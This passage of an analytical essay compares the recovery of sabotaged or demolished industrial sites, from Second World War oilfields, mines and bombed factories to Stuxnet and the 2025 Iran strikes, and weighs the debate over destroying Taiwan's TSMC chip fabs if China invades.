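Bringing specialists also mattered, but not always enough. Japan sent most of its oil workers and got three-quarters of the output back. Germany sent an entire brigade to Maikop and got almost nothing, partly because it lost the field so soon. If an occupier holds a site for a time H and needs a recovery time T to restart it, then

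useful time = H − T

or nothing at all if T is longer than H. At Nikopol the Germans held the mines for about 30 months, until February 1944, and needed 13 to restore full output, so they had around 17 months of full production. At Maikop H was less than six months and T, by the brigade's estimate, at least seven. The demolition there did not need to last for years. It only had to outlast the German occupation, and it might look much less impressive if the Germans had stayed until 1944.

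Kuwait is a useful comparison because the owners of its oilfields repaired them in peacetime, with money and all the foreign help they could use. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells as they retreated in early 1991. Firefighting crews from many countries capped the last well that November, though some experts had expected the fires to burn for years. According to the US Energy Information Administration, Kuwait produced an average of 1.78 million barrels a day in 1989, 0.19 million in 1991, 1.06 million in 1992 and 1.85 million in 1993.

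Kuwait took about two years to get back to normal. In a similar time, and during a war, Japan restored three-quarters of the output of the oilfields it had captured, though the Dutch had done less damage. This suggests that, for oilfields at least, demolition alone delays the new holder by a year or two. A longer delay also requires keeping the new holder from bringing in people, power and equipment.

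Some German forecasts of recovery time were surprisingly good. The German official responsible for the Donbas mines was rightly cautious in November 1941, when he wrote that restoring them fully would take many years, even with the help of all the relevant industry in Europe, and that no one could hope for more than 10 to 20 percent. Göring, who was far from the Maikop oil fields and wanted their oil, expected far too much from them. Similarly, an engineer's estimate made after inspecting the damage to a captured fab would deserve more weight than any earlier government announcement.

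### Paralysis instead of demolition

If missing machines are a bigger obstacle than blast damage, owners might do better to remove a few vital parts and leave the rest intact. The Germans called this *Lähmung*, or paralysis, and its appeal was that the owner could put the parts back later.

As the German army retreated through France and the Low Countries in 1944, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, argued for paralysing factories rather than destroying them. In his memoirs, he says he persuaded Hitler by arguing that Germany would need the factories in working order if it was going to win them back, as Hitler insisted it would. Hitler could hardly disagree without admitting that he did not expect to recapture them.

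The best direct comparison of demolition and paralysis comes from the Soviet side, at Nikopol, where ore has to go through a concentrating plant before steelmakers can use it. Soviet crews had completely destroyed three of the four concentrating plants and left the fourth standing but removed many of its motors. The Germans found the motors nearby, put them back, and had the plant running again in December 1941, about four months after they arrived. To replace the other three, they started building new plants that they planned to open in 1943, so demolition gained the Soviets well over a year.

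Paralysis can fail this way, but the crews had made an avoidable mistake by leaving the motors nearby. At Kryvyi Rih, the Germans also searched the railway lines for wagons of dismantled equipment that had not got away. When the machines reached the Urals, the Germans had to find replacements elsewhere, and the Soviets could use the originals to make weapons. Paralysis therefore works best when the parts are taken far from the plant and the occupier has no similar plant to strip for replacements.

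For a fab, the equivalent would be to fly a few essential scanner modules out of Taiwan. Crews would have to take the same modules from every scanner, so that an occupier could not assemble a working one from the parts left behind.

### Orders and threats that nobody carried out

On March 19, 1945, as Allied armies closed in on Germany from both sides, Hitler ordered the destruction of everything in the country that the enemy could use, including industry, transport, communications and supplies. In the order, often called the Nero Decree, he explicitly rejected the option of only disabling plants. He said it was a mistake to think that Germany could restart them later, because the enemy would leave nothing standing when it withdrew. The army was to destroy military and transport installations, and the regional Nazi party leaders were to destroy the factories and utilities.

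Most of the factories survived. Speer travelled around western Germany urging officials and industrialists not to comply, and many had already decided not to. Managers and workers at mines and factories hid explosives or kept demolition squads out. On March 30 Hitler gave Speer's ministry control over how the order would apply to industry, and accepted that in some cases plants could be disabled instead of destroyed. Speer used this authority to delay demolitions until Allied troops arrived. The army did blow up many bridges, which suggests that orders were more likely to be carried out where soldiers were in charge.

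Speer later claimed the credit for saving the plants, but historians have become sceptical of his account. In 2003 Heinrich Schwendemann drew attention to a memorandum that Speer wrote on March 18, 1945, the day before the decree, calling for drastic measures to defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine. Speer was evidently less eager to end the war than he later claimed. He also could not have saved thousands of plants by himself. Local people had their own reasons to disobey the decree, since they would need jobs, coal and electricity whoever won.

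The economic historian Werner Abelshauser estimates that West German industry had about a fifth more fixed capital in 1945 than in 1936, even after years of bombing. Demolishing all of German industry in those weeks was probably impossible, but officials also found ways around the decree, even though it came from a dictator who could have people shot for disobeying.

By contrast, the people who ordered or carried out the successful demolitions were often outsiders or had somewhere to go. A British officer led the destruction of Romania's oilfields and left with the retreating army. Soviet managers and many skilled workers went east with their machines. Wrecking a factory is much easier for people who do not have to live next to the ruins, and a plan that relies on a plant's own staff should allow for that.

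Swedish iron ore was vital to German steelmaking during the Second World War, and Sweden let Germany know that it would wreck the mines if Germany invaded. It never had to do so. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) cites this as a precedent for its proposal that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's plants. The paper gives the case one sentence, relying on a 1960 article by Gunnar Hägglöf, a Swedish diplomat who had negotiated trade with Germany during the war.

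Germany never invaded Sweden, so the threat may have worked. But Germany also had other reasons to leave Sweden alone. It was already buying most of the ore it wanted, roughly 8 to 10 million tonnes in a typical war year. Sweden had an army, and until 1943 it let German troops cross its territory by rail. An invasion would also have tied down soldiers whom Germany needed elsewhere.

Trade alone does not fully explain why Germany did not attack Sweden, because Germany did attack another of its main suppliers. The Soviet Union provided 75,000 of the 116,000 tonnes of manganese ore that Germany imported in the first half of 1941, according to Riedel. Germany then invaded, lost the supply and spent a year rebuilding the mines. Hitler wanted much more than ore, including land and the destruction of the Soviet state, so a threat to a few mines was unlikely to stop him. Germany mainly wanted ore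 from Sweden, so the Swedish threat is a weaker precedent for deterring an attacker whose main goal is territory.

German planners saw the risk of scorched earth in Ukraine before the invasion. In February 1941 General Georg Thomas, who headed the armed forces' procurement office, told Hitler that the economic gains depended on occupying the territory quickly and on Soviet forces destroying little of it. Germany took this as a reason to advance faster and to prepare repair crews. Japan did much the same in the East Indies.

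## Attacks on factories and how fast production recovered

The German and Japanese occupiers had to restart plants that other people had built and then wrecked. An owner who keeps a damaged factory has an easier job, because the staff know the machines and suppliers want to help. The owner's recovery time is therefore a rough minimum for an occupier facing the same damage. The figures below are for four attacks and one accident.

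| Target | Damage | Output lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweinfurt ball-bearing works, August and October 1943 | Heavy to buildings, much lighter to machines | 65% in September 1943 | About a year |
| Norsk Hydro heavy-water plant, February 1943 | Concentrating equipment and stored heavy water | All of it | Five months |
| Natanz enrichment plant, 2009–10 | About 1,000 of 8,692 centrifuges | Disputed | Partial after about eight months |
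| TSMC fabs, August 2018 | A virus on machines and computers, nothing broken | About 2% of a quarter's revenue | Three days |
| Iran's enrichment plants, June 2025 | Most or all centrifuges at the main sites | All known enrichment | No known restart by March 2026 |

### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt

In 1943 Allied planners looking for a chokepoint in German industry chose ball bearings, which go into almost anything with a turning shaft. German aircraft makers alone used 2.4 million a month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010). A few plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt supplied between half and two-thirds of the country's bearings.

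American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on August 17 and destroyed or damaged 663 machines at the Kugelfischer works, according to the official air force history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Output from the department that made the balls fell from 140 tons in July to 50 in September, and began to rise only in November. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) found from the industry's records that Schweinfurt as a whole produced 35 percent of its normal output in September.

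Speer remembered a drop of 38 percent, which is compatible with the 65 percent figure if he meant Germany as a whole. The plants made between half and two-thirds of the country's bearings, so a 65 percent fall there would cut national output by 33 to 43 percent.

A second raid on October 14 was more accurate. It damaged about 10 percent of the machines, including some in critical departments, but Allied analysts estimated that over half of Germany's bearing capacity was gone. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, told reporters, "Now we have got Schweinfurt." A collapsed factory roof can look decisive in an aerial photograph, but the heavy machine tools underneath often survive. The Strategic Bombing Survey found the same pattern in most raids of this kind.

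The Germans put one official in charge of the recovery, with unlimited priority for men and materials. He spread production over more sites, and engineers redesigned equipment to use simpler or more plentiful bearings. Buyers looked for finished bearings in Sweden and Switzerland. Stocks covered only six to eight weeks, and for a time factories sent men with knapsacks to collect whatever the bearing plants had made that day. But the Americans did not return for four months, and by the autumn of 1944 output had returned to its old level despite further raids. The survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

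Speer thought the Allies had thrown away a victory by stopping, and Air & Space Forces Magazine agrees. The survey judged that prompt further raids might have made the shortage critical. Speer is not a neutral witness, since his reputation rested on having kept production going against the odds, but the knapsacks suggest that the margin was thin. The Americans, however, could not sustain repeated raids. They had no fighters that could escort the bombers that far, and so they lost 60 of the 291 bombers they sent on October 14, and 148 in six days.

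### Heavy water in Norway

Norsk Hydro's plant at Vemork, Norway, was a much narrower chokepoint, because no other plant in the world made heavy water in industrial quantities. German physicists wanted heavy water as a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that uranium can sustain a chain reaction. A tonne of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of heavy water. Norsk Hydro could extract it because it was already splitting enormous amounts of water to make fertiliser, using some of Europe's cheapest electricity.

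On February 28, 1943, nine Norwegian soldiers blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water. More than 100 gallons of it (about 380 litres) drained away, according to Archaeology's *The Secrets of Sabotage*. The plant was out of action for one and a half to two months, but production stopped for five, according to the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes in *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995). Refilling the system probably took the extra months, since heavy water becomes concentrated gradually, over many stages. A fab that restarts with empty production lines has a similar wait.

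That November, 173 American bombers attacked Vemork and killed 21 Norwegians. The bombs hardly damaged the concentrating equipment, which was in a cellar. The company, now called Hydro, says the raid did destroy the power station and the electrolysis plant that fed the cellar, and the Germans gave up production there. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry taking the remaining heavy water towards Germany, killing 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers.

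In total, Germany received about 2.5 tonnes of heavy water from Vemork, half of what it might have had without the attacks. The attacks succeeded against the plant but had little effect on the German nuclear programme. Grimnes notes that Germany had already given up on a bomb by the autumn of 1942, before the first attack, because its physicists could not promise one for three or four years. A shortage of heavy water may have contributed to Germany's later failure to build a working reactor. Heavy water was also less essential than it seemed, since the Americans used pure graphite as a moderator instead.

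### Counting centrifuges or counting uranium

The dispute over the Natanz attack is about what to measure. Natanz is Iran's main enrichment site, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Stuxnet, a malicious program that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, apparently wrecked some of those centrifuges in 2009 and early 2010.

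*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) bases its count on reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009 and replaced about 1,000 of them around the end of that year. Perhaps 10 percent of these machines break each year, but at that rate Iran would have lost only about 220 in three months. In the worst-hit section, inspectors found that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges. Six groups were still out of operation in August 2010.

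Yet the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same three months and stayed higher. Albright and colleagues reply that output was still far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce, and that after February 2010 Iran was feeding in more raw uranium per kilogram of product. The plant may therefore have lost production even though its output rose. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) notes that Iran also briefly halted enrichment at Natanz in November 2010 without explanation.

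Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the evidence that Stuxnet did serious damage is circumstantial, and that the attack may even have helped Iran. One reason, summarised in Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), is that the attack exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix. According to a Cato Institute analysis, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. But Obama administration officials told the journalist David Sanger that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years.

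The growth of the stock shows that Stuxnet did not stop enrichment, but the attack could still have reduced how much Iran produced. Nobody can observe how much it would have produced otherwise. The most sensible assessment is a later report from Albright's own institute, quoted in Iran Times, which concluded that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium.

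The same report suggested that the loss might matter more over time, because Iran perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had installed about 9,000, and routine breakage and Stuxnet had each used up another 1,000. That would have left enough for 1,000 to 4,000 more. But by 2015 Iran had about 18,000 installed, so it either had more material than the institute thought or found a way to get more.

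### Iran's enrichment plants since 2025

Fifteen years later, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Israel began its attacks on June 13, 2025, and on June 22 American aircraft hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran then had roughly 20,000 centrifuges. Before the American raid, IAEA head Rafael Grossi had said that most of the centrifuges underground at Natanz were probably badly damaged or destroyed, because Israel had cut off their electricity. A centrifuge spinning at very high speed may not survive a sudden loss of power.

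An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said on July 2 that it was probably closer to two years. Grossi expected that Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as recovery, since a country could restart a few hundred centrifuges long before it had replaced 20,000.

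Iran still had its engineers' knowledge, although Israel killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. It may also have kept most of its 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Grossi thought that about half of this was in tunnels at Isfahan. Inspectors could not check the stockpile because Iran kept them out of the bombed plants. Satellite images also showed continued digging at a mountain site near Natanz that the bombers had not hit.

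There was much less evidence of new production. Iran's foreign minister said in November 2025 that the country was not enriching uranium anywhere. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in written testimony in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity. The United States and Israel had begun a second bombing campaign on February 28, and the IAEA had already reported new damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz.

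At nine months, this stoppage was already longer than those caused by Stuxnet or the Norwegian saboteurs. But it is not a reliable measure of how long repairs take, because Iran had good reason to leave the plants in ruins while it expected more bombing. It may have been able to rebuild faster than it chose to.

### Three days at TSMC

TSMC's worst computer incident was an accident. On the evening of August 3, 2018, a virus entered the company's network with a newly installed machine and spread to fabs in Tainan, Hsinchu and Taichung, according to Caixin Global's *Taiwan Chipmaker Back Online After Outbreak of Suspected North Korean Virus* (2018). On August 5, TSMC (2018) announced that staff had recovered about 80 percent of the affected machines by 2 p.m. that day. They had recovered the rest by August 6. The most advanced fabs, which made 7-nanometre chips, took the longest to recover,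 according to Liberty Times.

TSMC at first expected to lose 3 percent of its revenue for the quarter, but later put the effect at about 2 percent. It made up three-quarters of the affected shipments before the quarter ended. Its annual report records a loss of NT$2.6 billion, or $85 million.

These fabs recovered quickly because nothing was broken and TSMC could clean the machines itself. An attacker trying to do lasting harm would presumably damage the machines.

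Five months later, a bad batch of photoresist contaminated wafers at a single TSMC fab. This cost the company NT$3.4 billion, according to its accounts for 2019, about 30 percent more than the virus had. Stopping a machine for three days mostly delays the wafers waiting for it, but a faulty chemical can ruin weeks of work before anyone notices.

### Why the victims so often recovered

The planners who targeted Schweinfurt were right that German industry needed ball bearings, but they underestimated how many ways it could get by with fewer. The attack on German fighter factories in February 1944 also failed. According to Engineering and Science Monthly, German aircraft officials estimated that the bombing would halve planned output for about two and a half months. Instead, production of single-engine fighters rose by 30 percent in March and had tripled by September.

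The Germans could do this because much of their industry had been working a single shift. Managers repaired the least damaged plants first, added shifts and offered extra rations for long hours. The Strategic Bombing Survey found that machine tools had again survived better than the buildings, and that the industry had far more capacity for building airframes than it was using, so the bombers had in effect destroyed spare capacity.

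Dispersal is a more disruptive defence. A factory split among a dozen small sites is hard to bomb, but it has to stop work while it moves and then depends on transport between the sites. In 1943 the German industries under attack lost as much production through reorganising as through the bombing, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. For this reason, Speer hesitated to move the bearing works after the first raid. An attack that destroys very little can therefore still reduce output a good deal if it leads the owner to disperse the factory.

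### The attack that worked

The campaign against Germany's synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal, was much more successful. The plants produced an average of 316,000 tons a month before the bombing began in May 1944. By September output was down to 17,000 tons. The Germans used up their stocks within about six months, and in early 1945 the 1,200 tanks they had massed on the Vistula could not move for lack of fuel.

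These plants could not restart one part at a time. *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (EUCMH, 2022) reproduces a German witness's answer to Allied interrogators after the war, in which he said that attacks on the chemical industry had been the hardest to counter. He explained that a machine shop can resume work with whatever tools are left, while a chemical plant needs at least one complete line, from the first stage to the last. The oil plants were also too large and interconnected to break up and hide.

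German crews repaired the plants quickly. Leuna, the largest, was partly working again about ten days after the first raid, and it reached 75 percent of capacity in early July after the second. But bombers attacked Leuna 22 times in all, which held its output to an average of 9 percent of capacity from the first attack until the end of the war.

A simple model shows why the timing matters so much. Suppose that each attack stops a plant completely, that output then climbs steadily back to normal over R days, and that the attackers return every A days. Average output, as a share of normal, is

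A / 2R, if A is shorter than R

1 − R / 2A, if A is longer than R

Suppose an attack stops all production at a hypothetical plant, which then recovers at a steady rate over 60 days. The plant loses the equivalent of only 30 days' normal production from a single attack. If it is attacked every 120 days, it still produces 75 percent of its normal output, but if it is attacked every 20 days, it produces only 17 percent. Anyone who proposes bombing data centres to stop a dangerous AI would likewise have to consider how quickly the data centres could recover and how often they could be attacked again.

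The Allies sent 6,552 bomber flights and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs to keep Leuna's production down, one and a half times the tonnage they dropped on Schweinfurt in the whole war. The oil plants also made much of Germany's nitrogen, which is essential for explosives, and the attacks cut monthly nitrogen output from about 75,000 tons to 20,000 by the end of 1944. Germany's largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because its hydrogen came from Leuna. So attacks did the most damage when they hit plants that supplied several other industries, had little in reserve and could not restart one section at a time.

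### Would a fab recover as quickly?

Like the machine shop, a fab has many copies of most tools, so it can lose some and keep working at a lower rate. But its steps form a sequence, like the oil plant's, and every wafer has to pass through all of them. If every machine of one kind is out of action, production stops.

EUV scanners are also much more delicate than anything at Schweinfurt. A lathe can survive a collapsed roof, but a scanner probably can't, because its mirrors are aligned to within a nanometre. Smoke or dust alone might ruin it. ASML delivers about 50 EUV scanners a year, so replacing 100 would take roughly two years, even if no other customer received any.

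The Renesas plant at Naka, Japan, which makes chips for cars, has recovered from both an earthquake and a fire. The earthquake of March 2011 stopped production for nearly three months, even though customers and suppliers sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help. In March 2021, a fire damaged about two dozen machines. Renesas restarted production in four weeks and was back to full capacity in a little over three months. Two incidents are thin evidence for a forecast. Renesas also had every toolmaker's cooperation both times, and the plant does not use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

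A fab could not recover in some of the ways that German factories did. Chipmakers already run their most advanced plants day and night because the machines cost so much, so they could not add shifts. They could hardly disperse production, because every site needs its own clean rooms and ultrapure water. Customers could not easily switch to another chipmaker either, since moving a design from TSMC's process to Samsung's or Intel's means redoing much of the engineering, which often takes a year or more.

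Capacity in other countries improves the outlook for the owner. TSMC has been making advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, and Samsung and Intel have advanced fabs of their own. Those plants could not replace Taiwan's output, but they could meet the most urgent needs during repairs and provide engineers and spare parts for the work. An occupier would get this help only if the owners of those fabs agreed to give it or the occupier seized the fabs too.

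## The argument over destroying Taiwan's chip plants

The best-known case for demolishing TSMC's fabs is *Broken Nest*, a 2021 paper by McKinney and Harris. Its main aim is to prevent a Chinese invasion by having Taiwan threaten to destroy the fabs so convincingly that it never has to do so. Whether this could work depends on how much Beijing cares about the fabs and whether it would believe the threat.

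### The "Broken Nest" proposal

The United States used to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by being able to defeat one, and in the 1990s it sent two aircraft carrier groups to the region to show that it could. McKinney and Harris think this no longer works, because China could probably overrun Taiwan even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond. This is one anonymous person's account, and 14 hours would be extraordinarily fast for conquering an island of 23.5 million people. McKinney and Harris argue that trying to regain the old advantage would start an arms race that the United States could not easily win. They also doubt that Beijing would believe a threat to bomb the Chinese mainland.

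Meanwhile, they say, Beijing has more to lose by waiting than it once did, because people in Taiwan identify less and less with the mainland. They therefore propose deterrence by punishment, so that even a successful invasion would leave China worse off. The title comes from the Chinese proverb "Beneath a broken nest, how can any egg stay whole?"

The central punishment is the destruction of TSMC's plants. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so its high-tech industries would lose their most important supplier during a war. McKinney and Harris also propose that Taiwan publicise plans to fire missiles at chip plants in China, including SMIC's in Shanghai, while the United States and its allies prepare to block chip exports to China.

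Beijing might doubt that Taiwan's leaders would give the order, so the paper suggests an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants "once an invasion was confirmed". It does not say who or what would confirm the invasion. Under the proposal, the United States and its allies would also announce that they would take in TSMC's engineers, and would plan with Taiwan to evacuate them quickly. McKinney said in a December 2021 interview that people can rebuild the plants in time, but only if they have the engineers.

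The package also includes guerrilla resistance, economic sanctions and a "green light" for Japan, South Korea and Australia to develop nuclear weapons. According to the paper, none of these punishments would be enough alone, but together they are meant to keep the peace for about a decade. Critics tend to discuss the threat to TSMC by itself.

The proposal also offers Beijing some reassurance. Washington would restate that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that it has no plans to support independence, while still opposing any use of force. It might withdraw some of its forces from the region, but only once the threats were credible, since China might otherwise see an opportunity to attack. The paper cites Mao Zedong's remark to Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want Taiwan back just then because it was "not wantable", a condition the proposal is meant to restore.

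In a 2022 podcast, Roger Cliff, a research professor at the US Army War College, summarised a reply to the paper written by Eric Chan of the US Air Force. Chan pointed out that the suggested reassurances were already American policy, and that polls in Taiwan consistently show large majorities for keeping the current ambiguous status. Cliff agreed that the reassurances would change little, which means the proposal's effect would depend almost entirely on its threats.

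### O'Brien, Colby and official policy

Robert O'Brien, who was Donald Trump's national security adviser until January 2021, brought the idea to a much wider audience. In March 2023, Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* quoted him as saying that America and its partners were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands." He compared the situation to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, which killed over 1,000 sailors. He described no plan, but when asked whether the plants would really be gone, he said, "I can't imagine they'd be intact."

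Churchill's attack on the French fleet is an example of denial, not deterrence. Germany had already defeated France, and Churchill wanted to keep the Germans from using the ships.

Eleven days after the Semafor story, O'Brien distanced himself from it at a press conference in Taipei. FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023) quotes him saying that the industry "isn't going to survive a war with China." In the broadcaster's Chinese version, his point is that the industry's people would not stay to live under Beijing's rule. Either way, he was now describing the loss of the industry as a consequence of war, not as something the United States would do. Taiwanese officials accused Semafor of distorting his words, according to a Liberty Times report that a contributor called Lin posted on the fact-checking site Cofacts. The headline did go further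 than he had, but he had said much the same the previous November, when he did not think "we would ever allow" China to take the factories intact, according to Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*.

Elbridge Colby was blunter in May 2023, when he was working at a think tank. He posted that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC intact and that this was "not just a Taiwanese decision", according to Data Center Dynamics. In 2024 he called disabling or destroying the company "table stakes", or the minimum response, if China was taking over Taiwan. He also argued that Beijing would see unwillingness by Taiwan to destroy TSMC as weak resolve and be more likely to invade, according to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*.

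McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to make the threat, and they wanted the United States to avoid anything that Beijing could treat as an act of war. Colby, by contrast, thought Washington should have a say whether or not Taiwan agreed. Hioe (2025), writing in the Taiwanese magazine New Bloom, called the idea outlandish and pointed out that bombing TSMC would be an act of war against Taiwan.

Trump then nominated Colby to run policy at the Pentagon. At his Senate hearing in March 2025, Colby said that Taiwan's fall "would be a disaster for American interests" and urged Taiwan to raise its defence spending closer to 10 percent of GDP, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, said Colby's views on Taiwan's importance seemed to have "softened considerably", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Consider the Nomination of Mr.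 Elbridge A. Colby* (2025).

Colby wrote his posts before he took office that April, so they are a private citizen's opinions, not government policy. The National Security Strategy that the White House published in late 2025 made deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority, preferably through military superiority, the approach McKinney and Harris had given up on. As of December 2026, neither Washington nor Taipei had publicly adopted a plan to destroy the fabs.

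In October 2022 Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed American official, that worst-case plans included evacuating Taiwan's chip engineers. Five days later Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that Taiwan's plans included neither an evacuation nor the destruction of TSMC, according to Army Technology.

### Would the threat change Beijing's mind?

China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the investor who advises Trump) argues that China would want the island just as much if it were poor and agrarian. If Beijing decides to attack, it will already have accepted the economic costs. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, also rejected the idea that the chip industry protects Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *'Silicon shield' can't help Taiwan deter China* (2023).

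McKinney answered in 2024 that this misunderstands deterrence. China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded because the costs outweighed the benefits. The chip industry is now part of that calculation. In June 2022, the prominent Chinese economist Chen Wenling called for China to seize TSMC, and the columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible "springboard" for the Chinese economy. McKinney admits that these examples do not settle the question. They show that some influential people in China see the fabs as a prize, but they do not show that Xi Jinping does.

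Chan's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns the size of the effect. A war would harm China so much that losing some chip plants would add little to the damage. Cliff agrees, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year and that a war would probably end most of that trade. Cliff also doubts that Chinese leaders would decide by comparing economic gains and losses. The Communist Party's legitimacy rests partly on recovering Taiwan, and if the island seemed about to be lost for good, they might accept almost any loss to prevent it.

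Even so, Cliff thinks anything that makes an attack less attractive to Beijing helps, as long as nobody relies on it alone. McKinney now says much the same, and calls the improvement marginal and hard to measure. A marginal deterrent can matter a great deal only if Beijing is almost undecided, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how close it is to deciding.

### The economic loss

Taiwan News reports that Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, told a conference in May 2023 that one idea for deterring China was to warn it that "we're going to blow up TSMC" if it invaded Taiwan. Michèle Flournoy, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Barack Obama, immediately objected that destroying the company would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year and halt manufacturing worldwide.

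McKinney calls this a strange argument, because an invasion would do enormous damage to the economy whether or not anyone destroyed the fabs. He adds that Flournoy seems to want the United States to keep buying advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan. He is right that demolition alone would not account for the $2 trillion loss, since an invasion would probably cut off the fabs' imported chemicals and parts within days, and most of that first year's output would be lost anyway.

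But Flournoy's objection is much stronger if Taiwan survives. A trigger that fires when an invasion begins would destroy the fabs before anyone knows who will win. If the invasion then failed, Taiwan would have destroyed its own most valuable industry. McKinney and Harris pay little attention to this because they expect China to win, but Cliff does not. Most of the simulated invasions also failed in wargames published in January 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

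If Taiwan destroyed its fabs too early, it might lose plants it could have kept. Waiting until defeat was certain would avoid this mistake, but by then Chinese troops might already be inside the fabs and able to stop Taiwan from destroying them.

### Taiwan's reaction and Beijing's

Even discussing the idea may weaken Taiwan. TSMC is a source of pride there, and Sacks argues that talk of destroying it makes people less willing to resist China and helps Chinese propagandists.

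The propagandists did use the paper. Neal Robbins reports in the SOAS China Institute's *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (2023) that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found 2,900 items of suspicious information from Chinese sources, beginning just after the paper appeared in late 2021. Many of them concerned TSMC. A video that circulated in September 2022 claimed that Janet Yellen, then US treasury secretary, had confirmed an American plan to destroy the company. The Taiwan FactCheck Center (2022) found that Yellen had made no such statement, and quoted a political scientist who traced the story to the personal opinion of academics writing in a journal.

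Moulton's remark spread in the same way. A clip on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, left out his statement that he was not advocating the idea, according to FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023). Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, still felt he had to respond, and said the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility.

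Chinese officials also took up the theme. Sacks reports that in March 2023 the foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why the United States talked of peace while secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". When Taiwan's president gave O'Brien an award later that month, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the governing party of "selling Taiwan away." In January 2025, under the headline *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'*, Global Times reported that Chen Binhua, a spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, had quoted Colby's posts and warned that the more Taiwan's government relied on the United States, the more harm would come to the island.

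McKinney complains that the campaign almost always omitted the invasion, and says he and Harris had left the decision to Taiwan's leaders. This is a fair complaint about how their paper was treated. But Colby had written that the decision was not Taiwan's alone, so Beijing could now cite a real American who wanted to destroy TSMC without Taiwan's consent.

These statements are weak evidence of whether the threat would deter China. Beijing might have attacked the idea out of fear, or only because the story frightened people in Taiwan. The officials were speaking largely to people in Taiwan and would have had good reason to say the same things in either case.

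### Would captured fabs run anyway?

Sacks objects mainly that demolition is unnecessary, because foreign suppliers could stop a captured fab by withdrawing. Mark Liu made a similar point when he was TSMC's chairman. Chen Ming-tong told legislators that this "golden hen" would not lay golden eggs even if China got hold of it. Sims also reports, in *Former Trump official claims the US would destroy TSMC plants*, that TSMC thinks there are much less violent ways to neutralise its factories.

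McKinney replies that such statements are almost an invitation to take TSMC. He expects Chinese engineers would eventually get the fabs running well enough, as they did with older lithography machines. YMTC's experience gives him some support. It kept producing memory chips after its American suppliers withdrew service, though it still had ASML's help and had never used EUV scanners.

The two sides are really disagreeing about a probability, and a short calculation shows how much depends on it. Let V be the value to China of working fabs, f the chance that they would fail after capture even if nobody touched them, and q the chance, as Beijing sees it, that Taiwan would carry out its threat. Without the threat, China can expect to gain (1 − f)V. With the threat, it can expect (1 − q)(1 − f)V. The threat therefore reduces the expected prize by

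q(1 − f)V

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that the threat is real (q = 0.5). If it also sees an 80 percent chance that captured fabs would fail anyway, the threat takes away only 10 percent of V. If it puts that chance at 20 percent, the threat takes away 40 percent of V, although demolition would do the same harm to Taiwan in both cases.

So the threat is most useful if Beijing is confident it could run the fabs, whether or not it is right. Chen and Liu were trying to reduce that confidence, which costs much less than explosives. But Beijing can ask its own engineers whether they could run the fabs.

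### Why Taiwan might not carry out the threat

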